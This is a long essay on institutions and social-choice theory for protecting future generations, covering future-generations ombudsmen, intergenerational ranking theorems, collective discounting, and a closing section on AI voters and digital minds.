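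Israel's only commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, worked inside parliament and covered a dozen policy areas, including education, health and the environment but not defence. His right to enough time to prepare an opinion gave him leverage, because even a short delay can cause problems for a government with a budget deadline. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint a successor. Members had complained about the cost of the office and how much it could interfere in their work.

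Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, was an environmental lawyer with his own staff and stronger powers of investigation. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution without any other party's support. A reorganisation then put a single ombudsman in charge. The advocate for future generations became a deputy, who had to persuade the ombudsman to use most of the office's powers. Orbán's government was weakening several independent checks on its authority at the time, so the change was probably not a judgment on Fülöp's work. The new constitution requires the state to preserve natural resources for future generations.

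The Welsh commissioner can embarrass public bodies but can't overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and in June 2019 the First Minister cancelled it against the advice of a planning inspector. He cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made. Finland's committee consists of 17 members of parliament and rarely handles legislation. It has lasted for more than three decades, perhaps because members of parliament have no reason to see it as a rival.

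Only the two bodies that could most easily obstruct a government lost their independence. This pattern fits the idea that politicians tolerate advocates for future people only as long as they don't get in the way, though four cases can't prove that power was the cause. Founders Pledge describes the creation of future-focused bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom as a recent success. That judgment seems premature, because a government can create such a body without changing any of its decisions. These offices have dealt mainly with problems that develop over decades, such as pollution and public health, so they provide little evidence of how an advocate for people a million years away would perform.

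### The UN Declaration

An earlier version of the chapter *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) listed several ideas then before the United Nations: a Trusteeship Council to represent future generations, a Futures Lab, a special envoy and a declaration. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the declaration, governments promised to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, make more use of evidence and foresight, and avoid foreseeable harm to later generations.

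The Declaration isn't legally binding and gives nobody a vote, a veto or a right to sue on behalf of future people. It took note of the Secretary-General's plan to appoint an envoy but did not create the post. Its main follow-up is a high-level meeting on progress, to be held during the Assembly session that begins in September 2028. In 2025 the Secretary-General proposed cutting the UN's regular budget by about 15 per cent because money was short, which made it a bad time to create new offices. The European Commission made one of its members responsible for intergenerational fairness in December 2024, but its president had announced that plan before the UN adopted the Declaration.

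### Would stronger institutions displace today's citizens?

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed going further than most existing offices. Longtermism is the view that people should give significant moral weight to their effects on the distant future. John and MacAskill recommended four reforms:

1. Research institutes and archivists within government, to improve and preserve knowledge about long-term problems.
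2. Posterity impact assessments, which would require governments to examine how a proposed law would affect later generations.
3. Futures assemblies, in which ordinary citizens would deliberate on behalf of people not yet born.
4. A house of the legislature devoted to future generations.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that no such programme can both succeed and remain democratic. They think an institution could reliably protect the far future only if voters could not dissolve it or reverse its decisions, experts held authority, public pressure had little effect on it, and future people's interests prevailed in any conflict. But democracy, in their view, requires regular elections, decisions that later majorities can change, officials who answer to people alive at the time, and a future that remains open to political argument.

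They test whether the two are compatible by replacing these parts of democracy one at a time. They conclude that a country that made all the replacements could still hold elections but would no longer be a democracy. They accept that saving humanity might justify this, and object only to the claim that nothing democratic would be lost.

A commenter on the essay replied that a longtermist might want the five features, but an institution can be useful without them. A policy that a simple majority can repeal still does some good while it lasts. A country could set aside 10 per cent of its public resources for the long term and allocate the rest in the usual way. Longtermists also have their own reason to leave important decisions to later generations, who will probably know more about how to improve the future.

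This reply works well for three of John and MacAskill's four reforms. A research institute, an impact assessment or an advisory assembly takes no decision away from voters, who can ignore it or shut it down. The legislative house could take decisions away from voters if it can block laws, although much would depend on who chose its members and whether voters could abolish it. Gregory and Maheshwari say that their argument applies even to longtermists who give the future only moderate weight. This doesn't seem right, because someone can give future people's interests significant weight without multiplying them by 12,500.

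But their essay also answers the commenter well. They describe an imaginary council that survives for fifty years while politicians ignore its advice and cut its budget, and they doubt that it would protect anyone. The histories of the Israeli and Hungarian offices suggest that this worry is realistic. Politicians who can easily remove an advocate may do so once she opposes something they want, but making her impossible to remove would leave her accountable to no one.

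Schmidt and Barrett believe that democracy and concern for the far future mostly support each other. They cite a study that found a strong positive correlation between democracy and a measure of how well governments pursue long-term goals. Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income and several other differences. These correlations don't show that democracy causes the better policies. Schmidt and Barrett also argue that free societies are less likely to lock in contested values. They cite survey evidence that most laypeople think the law should protect future people more than it does, so voters might consent to some of these reforms.

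Consent matters because the main argument for doing without it is dangerous. Barrett and Schmidt call it the stakes-sensitivity argument: moral objections to a policy lose their force when enough is at stake, as they may in a war or a natural disaster. Since almost any decision could affect trillions of future lives, a government that accepted the argument could use it to override elections permanently. Schmidt and Barrett warn that a perpetual state of emergency should alarm even longtermists, since whoever held the emergency powers might entrench bad values.

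Gregory and Maheshwari hold that no generation should permanently bind its successors. A worldwide majority that voted to divide up the galaxy would also violate this standard, even if everyone alive had taken part and every official answered to the voters. An official who could delay only irreversible steps, perhaps by a year or two, would help keep those choices open for later voters. She would not need a permanent post, special expertise or 12,500 votes for every living person, and today's citizens would keep the final say. Israel's commissioner had a weaker power of delay, and parliament let his office lapse after one term. A new office would therefore need strong public support before it first delayed something a government badly wanted.

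## Ranking outcomes when the generations have no end

A constitution could require officials to treat every generation equally and never to pass up a change that benefits someone and harms no one. If the number of generations is finite, officials can meet both requirements by adding up everyone's welfare and choosing the outcome with the largest total. This method stops working if the generations go on forever, because two very different outcomes can both have an infinite total.

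In this research, an outcome is an endless list of welfare levels, one for each generation. In the list 1, 0, 1, 0, …, for example, generations alternate between living well and living badly. Finite anonymity requires that a list stay equally good when two generations swap welfare levels. Repeated swaps can produce any rearrangement of a finite number of generations, so no such rearrangement makes a list better or worse. Under the Pareto principle, one list is better than another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.

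### When equality conflicts with improvement

Compare two lists:

- A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- B: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Suppose outcome A gives successive generations welfare levels of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, while B gives them 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Generation 2 is better off in B and nobody is worse off, so B is better by the Pareto principle. But B is also a rearrangement of A. Generation 2 gets the 1 that belonged to generation 3, generation 3 gets the 1 that belonged to generation 5, and so on, while every 0 moves two places later. This uses each number in A exactly once. If every rearrangement of a list were equally good, B would be both better than A and equally good.

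Economists therefore usually settle for finite anonymity, which avoids this contradiction because getting from A to B moves infinitely many generations. It is a weak form of equality that doesn't, for instance, require 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … to be equally good. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes a stronger condition that does require this. It allows infinitely many swaps as long as they stay within blocks of a fixed length, and it is still compatible with the Pareto principle.

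### No index and no formula

Even finite anonymity conflicts with other reasonable conditions. The best-known result in Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) is that no transitive and complete ranking can satisfy finite anonymity, the Pareto principle and continuity together. A ranking is complete if, for every pair of lists, it places one above the other or ranks them equal. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Suppose every list in a sequence is at least as good as some list L, and the lists approach a final list, with the largest difference for any generation shrinking to zero. Then the final list must also be at least as good as L.

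A short argument shows why the three conditions conflict. Suppose generation 1 has a welfare of 1, and each fraction from 0 up to but not including 1 belongs to exactly one later generation. Eleven generations then swap welfare levels. Generation 1 takes the 0, the generation that had 0 takes 0.1, the one that had 0.1 takes 0.2, and so on, until the one that had 0.9 takes the 1. By finite anonymity, the new list of welfare levels is as good as the old one, although generation 1 has lost everything and ten others have gained only 0.1 each. With smaller steps, a hundred generations gain 0.01 each, or a thousand gain 0.001. These lists approach one in which generation 1 has lost everything and nobody has gained. By continuity, that list is at least as good as the original, but by the Pareto principle it is worse.

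In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical index of outcomes, continuous or not, can satisfy both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle, even if welfare has only two possible levels, 0 and 1.

Such an index would need more non-overlapping gaps between scores than the number line can hold. Suppose the generations are paired one-to-one with the fractions between 0 and 1. For any number *r* in that range, one list gives 1 to the generations with fractions below *r* and 0 to the others. A second list is slightly better because it gives one more generation a 1, so the index has to leave a gap between the scores of the two lists. Raising *r* improves life for infinitely many generations, which outweighs the one extra 1, so the gap for a higher *r* must lie entirely above the gap for a lower *r*. Every gap contains a fraction and the gaps don't overlap, so each *r* would need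 a fraction of its own, which is impossible because there are more values of *r* than fractions.

A complete ranking doesn't have to come from an index, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. The result applies to complete, transitive rankings of lists whose welfare levels can be any number from 0 to 1. It requires finite anonymity and only a weak Pareto principle, under which a list is better if every generation is better off. The other usual axioms of set theory, even with a weaker axiom that allows choices one after another, aren't enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of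 choice, nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove that it meets the conditions.

Lauwers reached a similar conclusion using only the welfare levels 0 and 1 and a Pareto principle that requires a list to be better when infinitely many generations gain and none loses. Any ranking that satisfies this principle and finite anonymity is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared such existence proofs to announcing that there is a treasure without revealing where it is, and Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever find it.

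Running totals of welfare can't rank every pair of endless lists without a rule for which dates count. For example, the total for 1, 0, 1, 0, … is ahead of the total for 0, 1, 0, 1, … after every odd-numbered generation and level with it after every even-numbered one. The first list is therefore better if the odd dates decide the matter, and the two are equal if the even dates do. To compare every pair of lists this way, someone would have to decide whether each possible set of dates counts, without contradicting themselves. Mathematicians call a suitable collection of decisions a free ultrafilter. They can prove from the axiom of choice that free ultrafilters exist, but they can't construct one, so a court couldn't apply a ranking that depended on one.

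### Why the first generation ends up in charge

The results so far start from the welfare of each generation. Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, instead used the framework of Arrow's theorem, with each generation as a voter. Arrow's proof repeatedly shrinks a powerful group of voters until only a dictator is left. With infinitely many voters, the shrinking may never end, so there need not be a dictator.

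Ferejohn and Page added a condition called stationarity, adapted from work by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Stationarity requires that if two outcomes are the same in the first period, removing that period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which outcome is better. They showed that any rule satisfying Arrow's conditions and stationarity must make the first generation a dictator. They left open whether any such rule exists, and Edward Packel proved in 1980 that none does if generations' preferences are unrestricted.

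In *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* (2010), Bossert and Suzumura trace part of the problem to how Ferejohn and Page wrote the condition, which still counted the first generation's preferences after removing the first period. Bossert and Suzumura remove those preferences too, and assume that each generation cares only about its own period. They keep the Pareto principle and Arrow's independence condition, and also require a tie whenever every generation is indifferent. Some rules meet these conditions, but all of them make the first generation a dictator.

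The proof uses two facts about who gets their way. For any group of generations, either that group always gets its way when its members agree, or everyone outside it does. And if two groups each always get their way, so do the generations that belong to both. Now suppose that every generation prefers a 1 to a 0, and consider three lists:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
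| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

P and Q both begin with a 1, and removing that 1 from each turns P into Q and Q into R. Stationarity therefore requires P to beat Q if and only if Q beats R.

Suppose generation 1 is not a dictator, so that generations 2 onwards always get their way when they agree. If the even-numbered generations always get their way, P and R both beat Q, which breaks stationarity. If the odd-numbered generations do instead, then so do generations 3, 5, 7 and so on, because they are both odd-numbered and later than generation 1. They prefer Q to both P and R, which again breaks stationarity.

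Making generation 1 a dictator avoids the contradiction. Generation 1 has the same welfare in P and Q, so the choice passes to generation 2, which prefers P. Once the first period is removed, generation 2 becomes the first generation, and for the same reason it prefers Q to R. Bossert and Suzumura prove that the only rule meeting all their conditions follows the first generation's preference, turns to the second's only if the first is indifferent, and so on. An outcome that the first generation slightly prefers therefore ranks higher even if every later generation would be miserable in it. Later generations can't hold the same power, because stationarity removes periods only from the beginning.

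These conditions leave out two things that might protect later generations. Bossert and Suzumura assume that the first generation doesn't care about its descendants, but it might. The rule also uses only which outcome each generation prefers, not how much each would gain or lose. The proof doesn't cover rules that compare the sizes of gains and losses, so those rules can satisfy stationarity without a dictator, and discounting is the most familiar one that does.

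### What each way out costs

Under discounting, a benefit counts for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, each year counts about 99 per cent as much as the year before. The weighted total is finite as long as welfare stays within fixed limits, so discounting gives a numerical index that compares every pair of lists and satisfies the Pareto principle. Koopmans showed in 1960 that some preference for earlier benefits follows from stationarity, continuity and a few other conditions.

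But discounting violates finite anonymity, because moving a benefit from one year to the next makes the outcome worse. Ferejohn and Page concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness "in a surprisingly strong fashion". At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, half the weight falls on the first 70 years, and all the years after year 1,000 together get about 0.005 per cent. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent only postpones the problem, since the years after about year 10,000 then get the same tiny share.

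Overtaking satisfies both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle, but not completeness. One list overtakes another if, from some generation onwards, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. List B overtakes list A because its total is 1 higher from generation 2 onwards. Neither of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … overtakes the other, because their totals keep drawing level.

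Such failures are common. If someone drew every welfare level in two lists at random from the same range, the lead would almost certainly keep switching between the lists forever. Zame had argued that every ranking with finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs of lists without a winner. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, found a mistake in this argument. They showed that some complete rankings pick a winner for almost every pair, although those rankings still depend on the axiom of choice. Zame's other theorems are correct. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no numerical index can reproduce the overtaking rule, so officials using it could not give each plan a score and would have to compare plans in pairs.

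Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, proposed that neither the present nor the future should be a dictator. The present is a dictator if, whenever one list beats another, there is a date after which no change could alter the result. Discounting makes the present a dictator. The future is a dictator if changes before a given date, however late, could never alter the result, as when people judge a list only by the level of welfare it eventually settles at. Chichilnisky found that none of the standard rules she examined, including discounting and overtaking, satisfied her conditions.

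A rule that does satisfy them adds a discounted part to a part that depends only on the very long run. The table compares three plans, using a rate of 1 per cent and giving the two parts equal weight:

| Plan | Discounted average | Long-run level | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a year for 1,000 years, then 1 forever | 10.0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 9 a year forever | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 0 a year for 1,000 years, then 10 forever | 0.0 | 10 | 5.0 |

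Discounting ranks the first plan highest, though it ruins everyone after year 1,000. Judging by the long-run level alone ranks the last plan highest, though it makes the first thousand years miserable. The combined rule ranks the steady plan highest. Chichilnisky also showed that the best plans under discounting are generally not close to the best plans under rules like this one.

The combined rule still violates finite anonymity, because its discounted part gives more weight to earlier years. The conditions also don't determine how much weight the long run should get. Lists in which welfare never stabilizes are even harder to rank, and extending the rule to all of them again requires something like the axiom of choice.

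There may also be no best plan. Suppose ten years of hardship would slightly raise welfare forever afterwards, but by too little to justify the hardship under discounting. The long-run part favours accepting the hardship at some point, while the discounted part favours delaying it. So waiting another year is always better, but never accepting the hardship is worse than accepting it late enough. A society that followed this rule year by year could postpone the hardship forever.

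### If the future is finite

Humanity will probably end, so theorems about endless generations may seem irrelevant. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, several of the problems would disappear. Adding up welfare would give a simple, complete and continuous index that satisfies the Pareto principle and ranks any rearrangement of a list as equally good. Lists A and B would no longer conflict either, because over 1,000 generations A contains 500 ones and B contains 501, so neither is a rearrangement of the other. The results of Diamond, Basu and Mitra, Zame and Lauwers all depend on there being no last generation.

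Discounting treats generations just as unequally when the future is finite. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years from now has a weight of about 0.00005, so helping one person today counts as much as helping 21,000 people then. Arrow's theorem applies in full to a finite number of generations, so a rule that uses only the generations' rankings and meets his other conditions must make one generation a dictator, even without stationarity, though it need not be the first generation.

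Equal weights can also be very demanding. If the present generation could give up 100 units of welfare to provide 0.004 units to each of the roughly 33,000 generations in the next million years, the total gain would be about 132 units and the sacrifice would be required. Many people would reject that conclusion, even though it involves only a finite number of generations.

Nobody knows when humanity will end, and the better of two plans may depend on the date. One might have the higher total if humanity lasts 5,000 years and the other if it lasts 50,000. Officials could weight each year by the probability that people will still be alive. With the extinction risk in Founders Pledge's example, 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit in 1,000 years would count roughly 7,700 times as much as it would at a 1 per cent discount rate. This kind of discounting is much easier to defend, because it reflects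 doubt that future people will exist rather than a belief that they matter less. But if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the generations never end, the expected total can be infinite, and the same ranking problems return.

### What a constitution-writer can use

A constitution usually forbids some choices and leaves the rest to elected governments, so it rarely needs a complete ranking of outcomes. It could bar a government from choosing any plan that another available plan overtakes, and leave the remaining choices to a vote. This rule would respect both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle, though officials would still need forecasts to apply it.

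If the drafters want a numerical index that works for an endless future, they have to give up one of those principles. They could use a discount rate for bridges and pensions, whose effects mostly come within a century, and add a separate limit on permanent damage for decisions with much longer effects. A duty to make long-term investments would need a deadline, because without one each government might have a good reason to leave the work to the next.

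Ferejohn and Page's result is a reason not to rely only on which outcome each generation would prefer. A rule also needs some estimate of how much each would gain or lose, even though people will dispute the estimates. Drafters should also be wary of stationarity, which can look like simple consistency. A generation that inherited great wealth could reasonably owe its successors more than a generation that inherited a ruined planet. A rule that reflected this difference would break stationarity, because its ranking of future outcomes would depend on what earlier generations had done.

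## When people disagree about how much the future counts

Officials who discount later benefits have to choose a rate, and the people they serve may want different ones. A group that compromises by averaging the views of its patient and impatient members discounts in a way that none of them does, and it makes plans that it will predictably abandon.

### Why an average changes its mind

Suppose Nora and Leo have an equal say over a shared fund. Nora discounts at 1 per cent a year and Leo at 5 per cent. Nora values a benefit a century away at 37 per cent of the same benefit today, while Leo values it at less than 1 per cent. When they compare this year with next year, both views matter and their joint rate is about 3 per cent. When they compare year 100 with year 101, Leo hardly cares about either, so the joint rate is close to Nora's.

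| Years from now | Nora's share of the combined weight | Joint discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 73% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% |

Now suppose they can take 100 from the fund in some year or 102 the year after. Nora would always wait for the extra 2 per cent, and Leo never would. If the choice is a century away, the group values the 102 at 19.0 and the 100 at 18.9, so it plans to wait. When the year arrives, the 102 is worth only 99.1 and the group takes the 100. The group changes its plan when the choice is 27 years away, because the joint rate then rises above 2 per cent. At any time, then, it plans to wait if a choice is at least 28 years away and to take the 100 if it is nearer.

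In larger groups, the most patient members dominate decisions about the distant future. If one person in a hundred doesn't discount the future at all and the rest discount it at 5 per cent a year, that person has as much influence over benefits 94 years away as the other 99 together. The other 99 have practically no influence over benefits 300 years away.

### A theorem about compromise

Nora and Leo could avoid the reversal by permanently fixing their rate at 3 per cent, but they would then reject some plans they both want. One such project gives them 1 now, costs them 10 in fifty years and gives them 20 in a century. Leo values it at +0.3 because he gives little weight to anything after the immediate gain. Nora values it at +2.3, mainly because of the gain at the end. At 3 per cent it is worth −0.2, so the group turns it down.

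The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that if people discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their preferences into a collective utility function must be time inconsistent, unless it is dictatorial or fails to respect unanimity. Respecting unanimity here means satisfying the Pareto principle from Arrow's theorem, which doesn't give anyone a veto.

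The working version, Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), explains that the theorem assumes everyone shares the same stream of benefits and each member discounts at a constant rate. People who discount at the same rate can combine very different tastes consistently, so differences in taste don't cause the problem. The conflict arises only with more than two dates, because with two, an average rate never overrules a unanimous group.

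Voting doesn't avoid the difficulty. In one of Jackson and Yariv's examples, three people compare the current plan with two alternatives. The first person cares only about the first period, the second counts each period half as much as the one before, and the third counts all periods equally.

| Plan | Change in each of three periods | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
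| Current | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Y | +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

X beats the current plan, Y beats X, and the current plan beats Y, each by two votes to one. Even the person with the middle rate loses a vote, because the other two prefer X to the current plan. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting leads to such cycles whenever no majority shares the same rate and voters can propose any plan. They extend the result to many supermajority rules. Voters can choose consistently if the plans on offer differ only in how far they move benefits in one direction, so a vote on how much to set aside for a single later date should avoid cycles.

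### Sixty planners in a laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people make such choices for others. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between payments to groups of three. The experimenters controlled how patient each group member was by using coloured tokens to stand for dates and giving each member a different exchange rate for each colour. Participants saw what every option was worth to each member.

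In one choice, an early payment was worth 105, 105 and 80 to the three members, for a total of 290, and a later one was worth 32, 144 and 80, for a total of 256. When both payments were pushed back by one period, the early one was worth 21, 95 and 80, for a total of 196, and the later one was worth 6, 130 and 80, for a total of 216. Anyone who maximized the total would therefore choose the early payment in the first case but wait for the later one in the second.

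Three quarters of the participants showed this present bias, and only one of the sixty was consistent. There seem to have been three such pairs of choices, so someone answering at random would have been consistent one time in eight. Just under a third of participants acted as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality. But nobody in the experiment waited for anything or reconsidered an earlier plan, so the results show how people combine other people's discount rates, not whether a real committee would overturn its own decision.

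### Keeping the plan by shifting the weights

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's theorem combines requirements that a group can separate. They distinguish three properties:

- **Time consistency:** if the group prefers a plan now, it will still prefer it when the time comes to carry it out.
- **Time invariance:** the group ranks future options in the same way whatever the date on which it decides.
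- **Stationarity:** at any one date, pushing two options back by the same amount doesn't change which the group prefers.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes different discount rates into account cannot satisfy stationarity, which also helped to make the first generation a dictator in Ferejohn and Page's result. So the group can be time consistent or time invariant, but not both. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance, so the group in their result had to be time inconsistent.

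To be time consistent, the group has to change its members' weights over time. Each year it multiplies each person's weight by the fraction of value that a benefit keeps, for that person, after a year's delay. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

*wᵢ*(*t*) = *wᵢ*(0)*δᵢᵗ* / Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼ*(0)*δⱼᵗ*

Here *δᵢ* is person *i*'s yearly fraction, about 0.99 for Nora and 0.95 for Leo. After a century Nora has 98 per cent of the weight, and the group waits for the 102 as planned. If the weights stay at 50–50, the group is time invariant and takes the 100.

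Leo may well object to losing nearly all his influence. Millner and Heal defend the shift with the example of Ada and Bertha, 60-year-old twins who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada, who is impatient, has spent most of her half, while Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what remains equally, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would think this unfair, because Ada has already benefited from her share. Shifting the weights has the same effect as judging each twin's welfare over the whole period since the inheritance.

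Their second example is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. In every generation some citizens want to use it quickly and others want to save it, and those alive at the time decide. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes this case better, since each generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh, though they don't claim that it should.

The argument about the twins doesn't apply to the oil. Ada at 70 is the person who spent the money at 60, but an impatient citizen in 2126 got nothing from what impatient citizens spent in 2026. It would be unfair to give that citizen 2 per cent of the say because people like her had their turn a century earlier. Shifting the weights therefore works well for a couple or a business partnership, but poorly for decisions that last many generations.

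Millner and Heal also say that the 2014 experiment tested only stationarity. Testing time consistency would have required carrying out the first part of a chosen plan and then asking participants whether they still wanted the rest. Households may do better than the laboratory planners. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending that rejected a single fixed discount rate but found considerable support for consistent planning with shifting weights.

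### Letting later generations vote on the rate

Jackson and Yariv require a planner to follow any preference that all present members share. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) requires this only if everyone in every later generation shares the preference too. The planner may therefore stop the living from ruining the environment, even if all of them want to. Under this weaker condition, she can use a constant discount rate and still give some weight to every person in every generation.

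But the planner has to be patient enough. Suppose people in every generation value benefits to the next generation half as much as their own, and benefits to the one after that a quarter as much. The planner wants each generation to count 80 per cent as much as the one before, which means weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64 on the first three periods. The first generation's own weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If she adds the second generation's views with a weight of 0.3, the second period rises to 0.8 and the third to 0.4. Adding the third generation's views with a weight of 0.24 brings the third period to 0.64. If she wanted each generation to count only 40 per cent as much as the one before, she would have to give the second generation's views a weight of −0.1, so she would rate a plan lower the more that generation valued it.

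When people in the same generation differ in patience, the limit on the planner's rate depends on their tastes. If they all value the same things equally, she must be more patient than the least patient person, so for Nora and Leo her rate would have to be below 5 per cent. If nobody's tastes are a weighted mixture of other people's, she must be more patient than the most patient person, at least over a long enough future, so her rate would have to be below 1 per cent. This limit is stricter because one person's enjoyment of roads can't replace another's enjoyment of parks, so the calculation has to work for each person separately. If the generations never end, the stricter limit applies even when everyone has the same tastes.

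Feng and Ke conclude that a social rate near zero is justifiable. But their theorem only sets a ceiling and gives no way to choose a rate below it. In a large population, one person who hardly discounts could force the planner to discount even less, provided nobody less patient has exactly the same tastes. The basic model also assumes that children inherit their parents' tastes and discount rates, which is hard to believe over a thousand years. And a planner who is allowed to overrule everyone alive would be as difficult to hold accountable as a proxy for future people.

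### How far apart the experts are

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2014 survey of economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. Of the 627 contacted, 185 gave figures. Their recommended rates for projects lasting more than a century ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2. More than three quarters found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. The answers varied less than those in a survey Martin Weitzman published in 2001, which ranged from −3 to 27 per cent.

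These rates are for discounting money, and they combine two reasons for doing so. Future people may be richer, so that an extra dollar helps them less, or their welfare may count for less simply because it comes later. Economists call the second reason pure time preference, and Nora and Leo disagree about it. The experts' most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5 per cent and the highest was 8 per cent. About 38 per cent of the experts chose 0.1 per cent or less.

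They also disagreed about what should determine the rate. On average they gave 62 per cent of the weight to justice towards future generations and 38 per cent to expected returns on financial assets. Experts who gave all the weight to financial returns tended to recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than those who gave it all to justice.

*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2023) found strong support for 2 per cent among philosophers too. Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

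The agreement on a 2 per cent discount rate is less helpful for the far future than it looks. A benefit a century away counts about seven times as much at 1 per cent as at 3 per cent, and a benefit a thousand years away counts about 330 million times as much. Two experts can also recommend 2 per cent for different reasons, one because she expects economic growth and the other because he cares less about later people. If growth stopped, her rate would fall to zero but his would stay at 2 per cent.

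### When to bind the people who come next

If Nora and Leo's group foresees that it will take the 100, it has a motive to take the choice away from whoever decides a century from now. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups with differing discount rates need a commitment device of this kind to avoid reversals.

If the same people will make the later choice and nothing else has changed, binding that choice now makes sense for the same reason as locking away one's savings. Even then, a group may be unable to agree on a commitment that changes anything. Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2015), in *Collective Commitment*, study groups whose members' power and preferences depend on earlier events. If power when the commitment is made is linked in a certain way to power later, the members can agree at the outset only to what would have happened anyway. The condition doesn't hold for a single person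 with inconsistent preferences, who can gain from a commitment.

The founders' case is weaker over a century because the people are different by then. Nora and Leo want their successors to wait for an extra 2 per cent, although they would refuse to wait for it themselves. Successors who took the money would only be doing what the founders did. Founders who adopted a rate of 1 per cent and applied it to themselves from the first year would have a much better case for binding anyone else.

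The founders of a fund would also have a better claim to bind their successors if reversing their decision would hurt people who come later still. At 2 per cent growth, a fund of 100 becomes 724 after a century. If the founders left it untouched for the sake of many later generations, the first generation after them has no special right to spend it all, and a rule against doing so protects the generations that follow.

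Binding is harder to justify if successors might change the plan because they have learned something. In the choice between 100 and 102, today's group gains only about 0.9 per cent by making its successors wait. A 1 per cent chance that the 102 will never arrive would cancel that gain, if free successors would take the 100 instead and bound ones would get nothing. It is hard to be 99 per cent sure that a fund will pay out as planned over a hundred years.

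Founders may also be able to choose a policy that their successors will have less reason to overturn. *Time consistent institutional design* suggests looking beyond today's best policy, because a later group may no longer find it best. Some policies are never the best but stay within a larger set of "undominated" policies in every period. Paying out a modest share of a fund each year might be such a policy. Nora would want to pay out less and Leo more, but both might prefer it to a plan that the group would abandon as soon as the money became available.

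## How advanced AI changes voters, persuasion and enforcement

Founders who want to bind later generations have always had to rely on people they would never meet to enforce their rules. Advanced AI could give them more dependable enforcers. It could also add billions of new voters, change how people decide how to vote, and leave governments with less need for anyone's consent.

### Votes for sale

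One person, one vote works partly because people are expensive to raise and their preferences are hard to control. A couple who wanted ten extra votes for their party would have to raise ten children, some of whom would probably vote for another party. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI systems would be cheap to produce and that their makers could tune their preferences. If every AI had a vote, AI voters could soon outnumber humans, and whoever bought the most computing power could win elections.

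If it cost one dollar to run a digital voter for long enough to cast a ballot, someone could outvote five billion human voters in a worldwide vote for a little over $5 billion. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. A minimum voting age would therefore hardly help, since a new mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience eighteen years in less than a week.

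The simplest defence is to give no AI a vote. That would be fair if AI systems were only tools, but Shulman and Bostrom think some could be conscious and have interests that matter for their own sake. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to political control, including over welfare payments and property rights, once they were a large majority.

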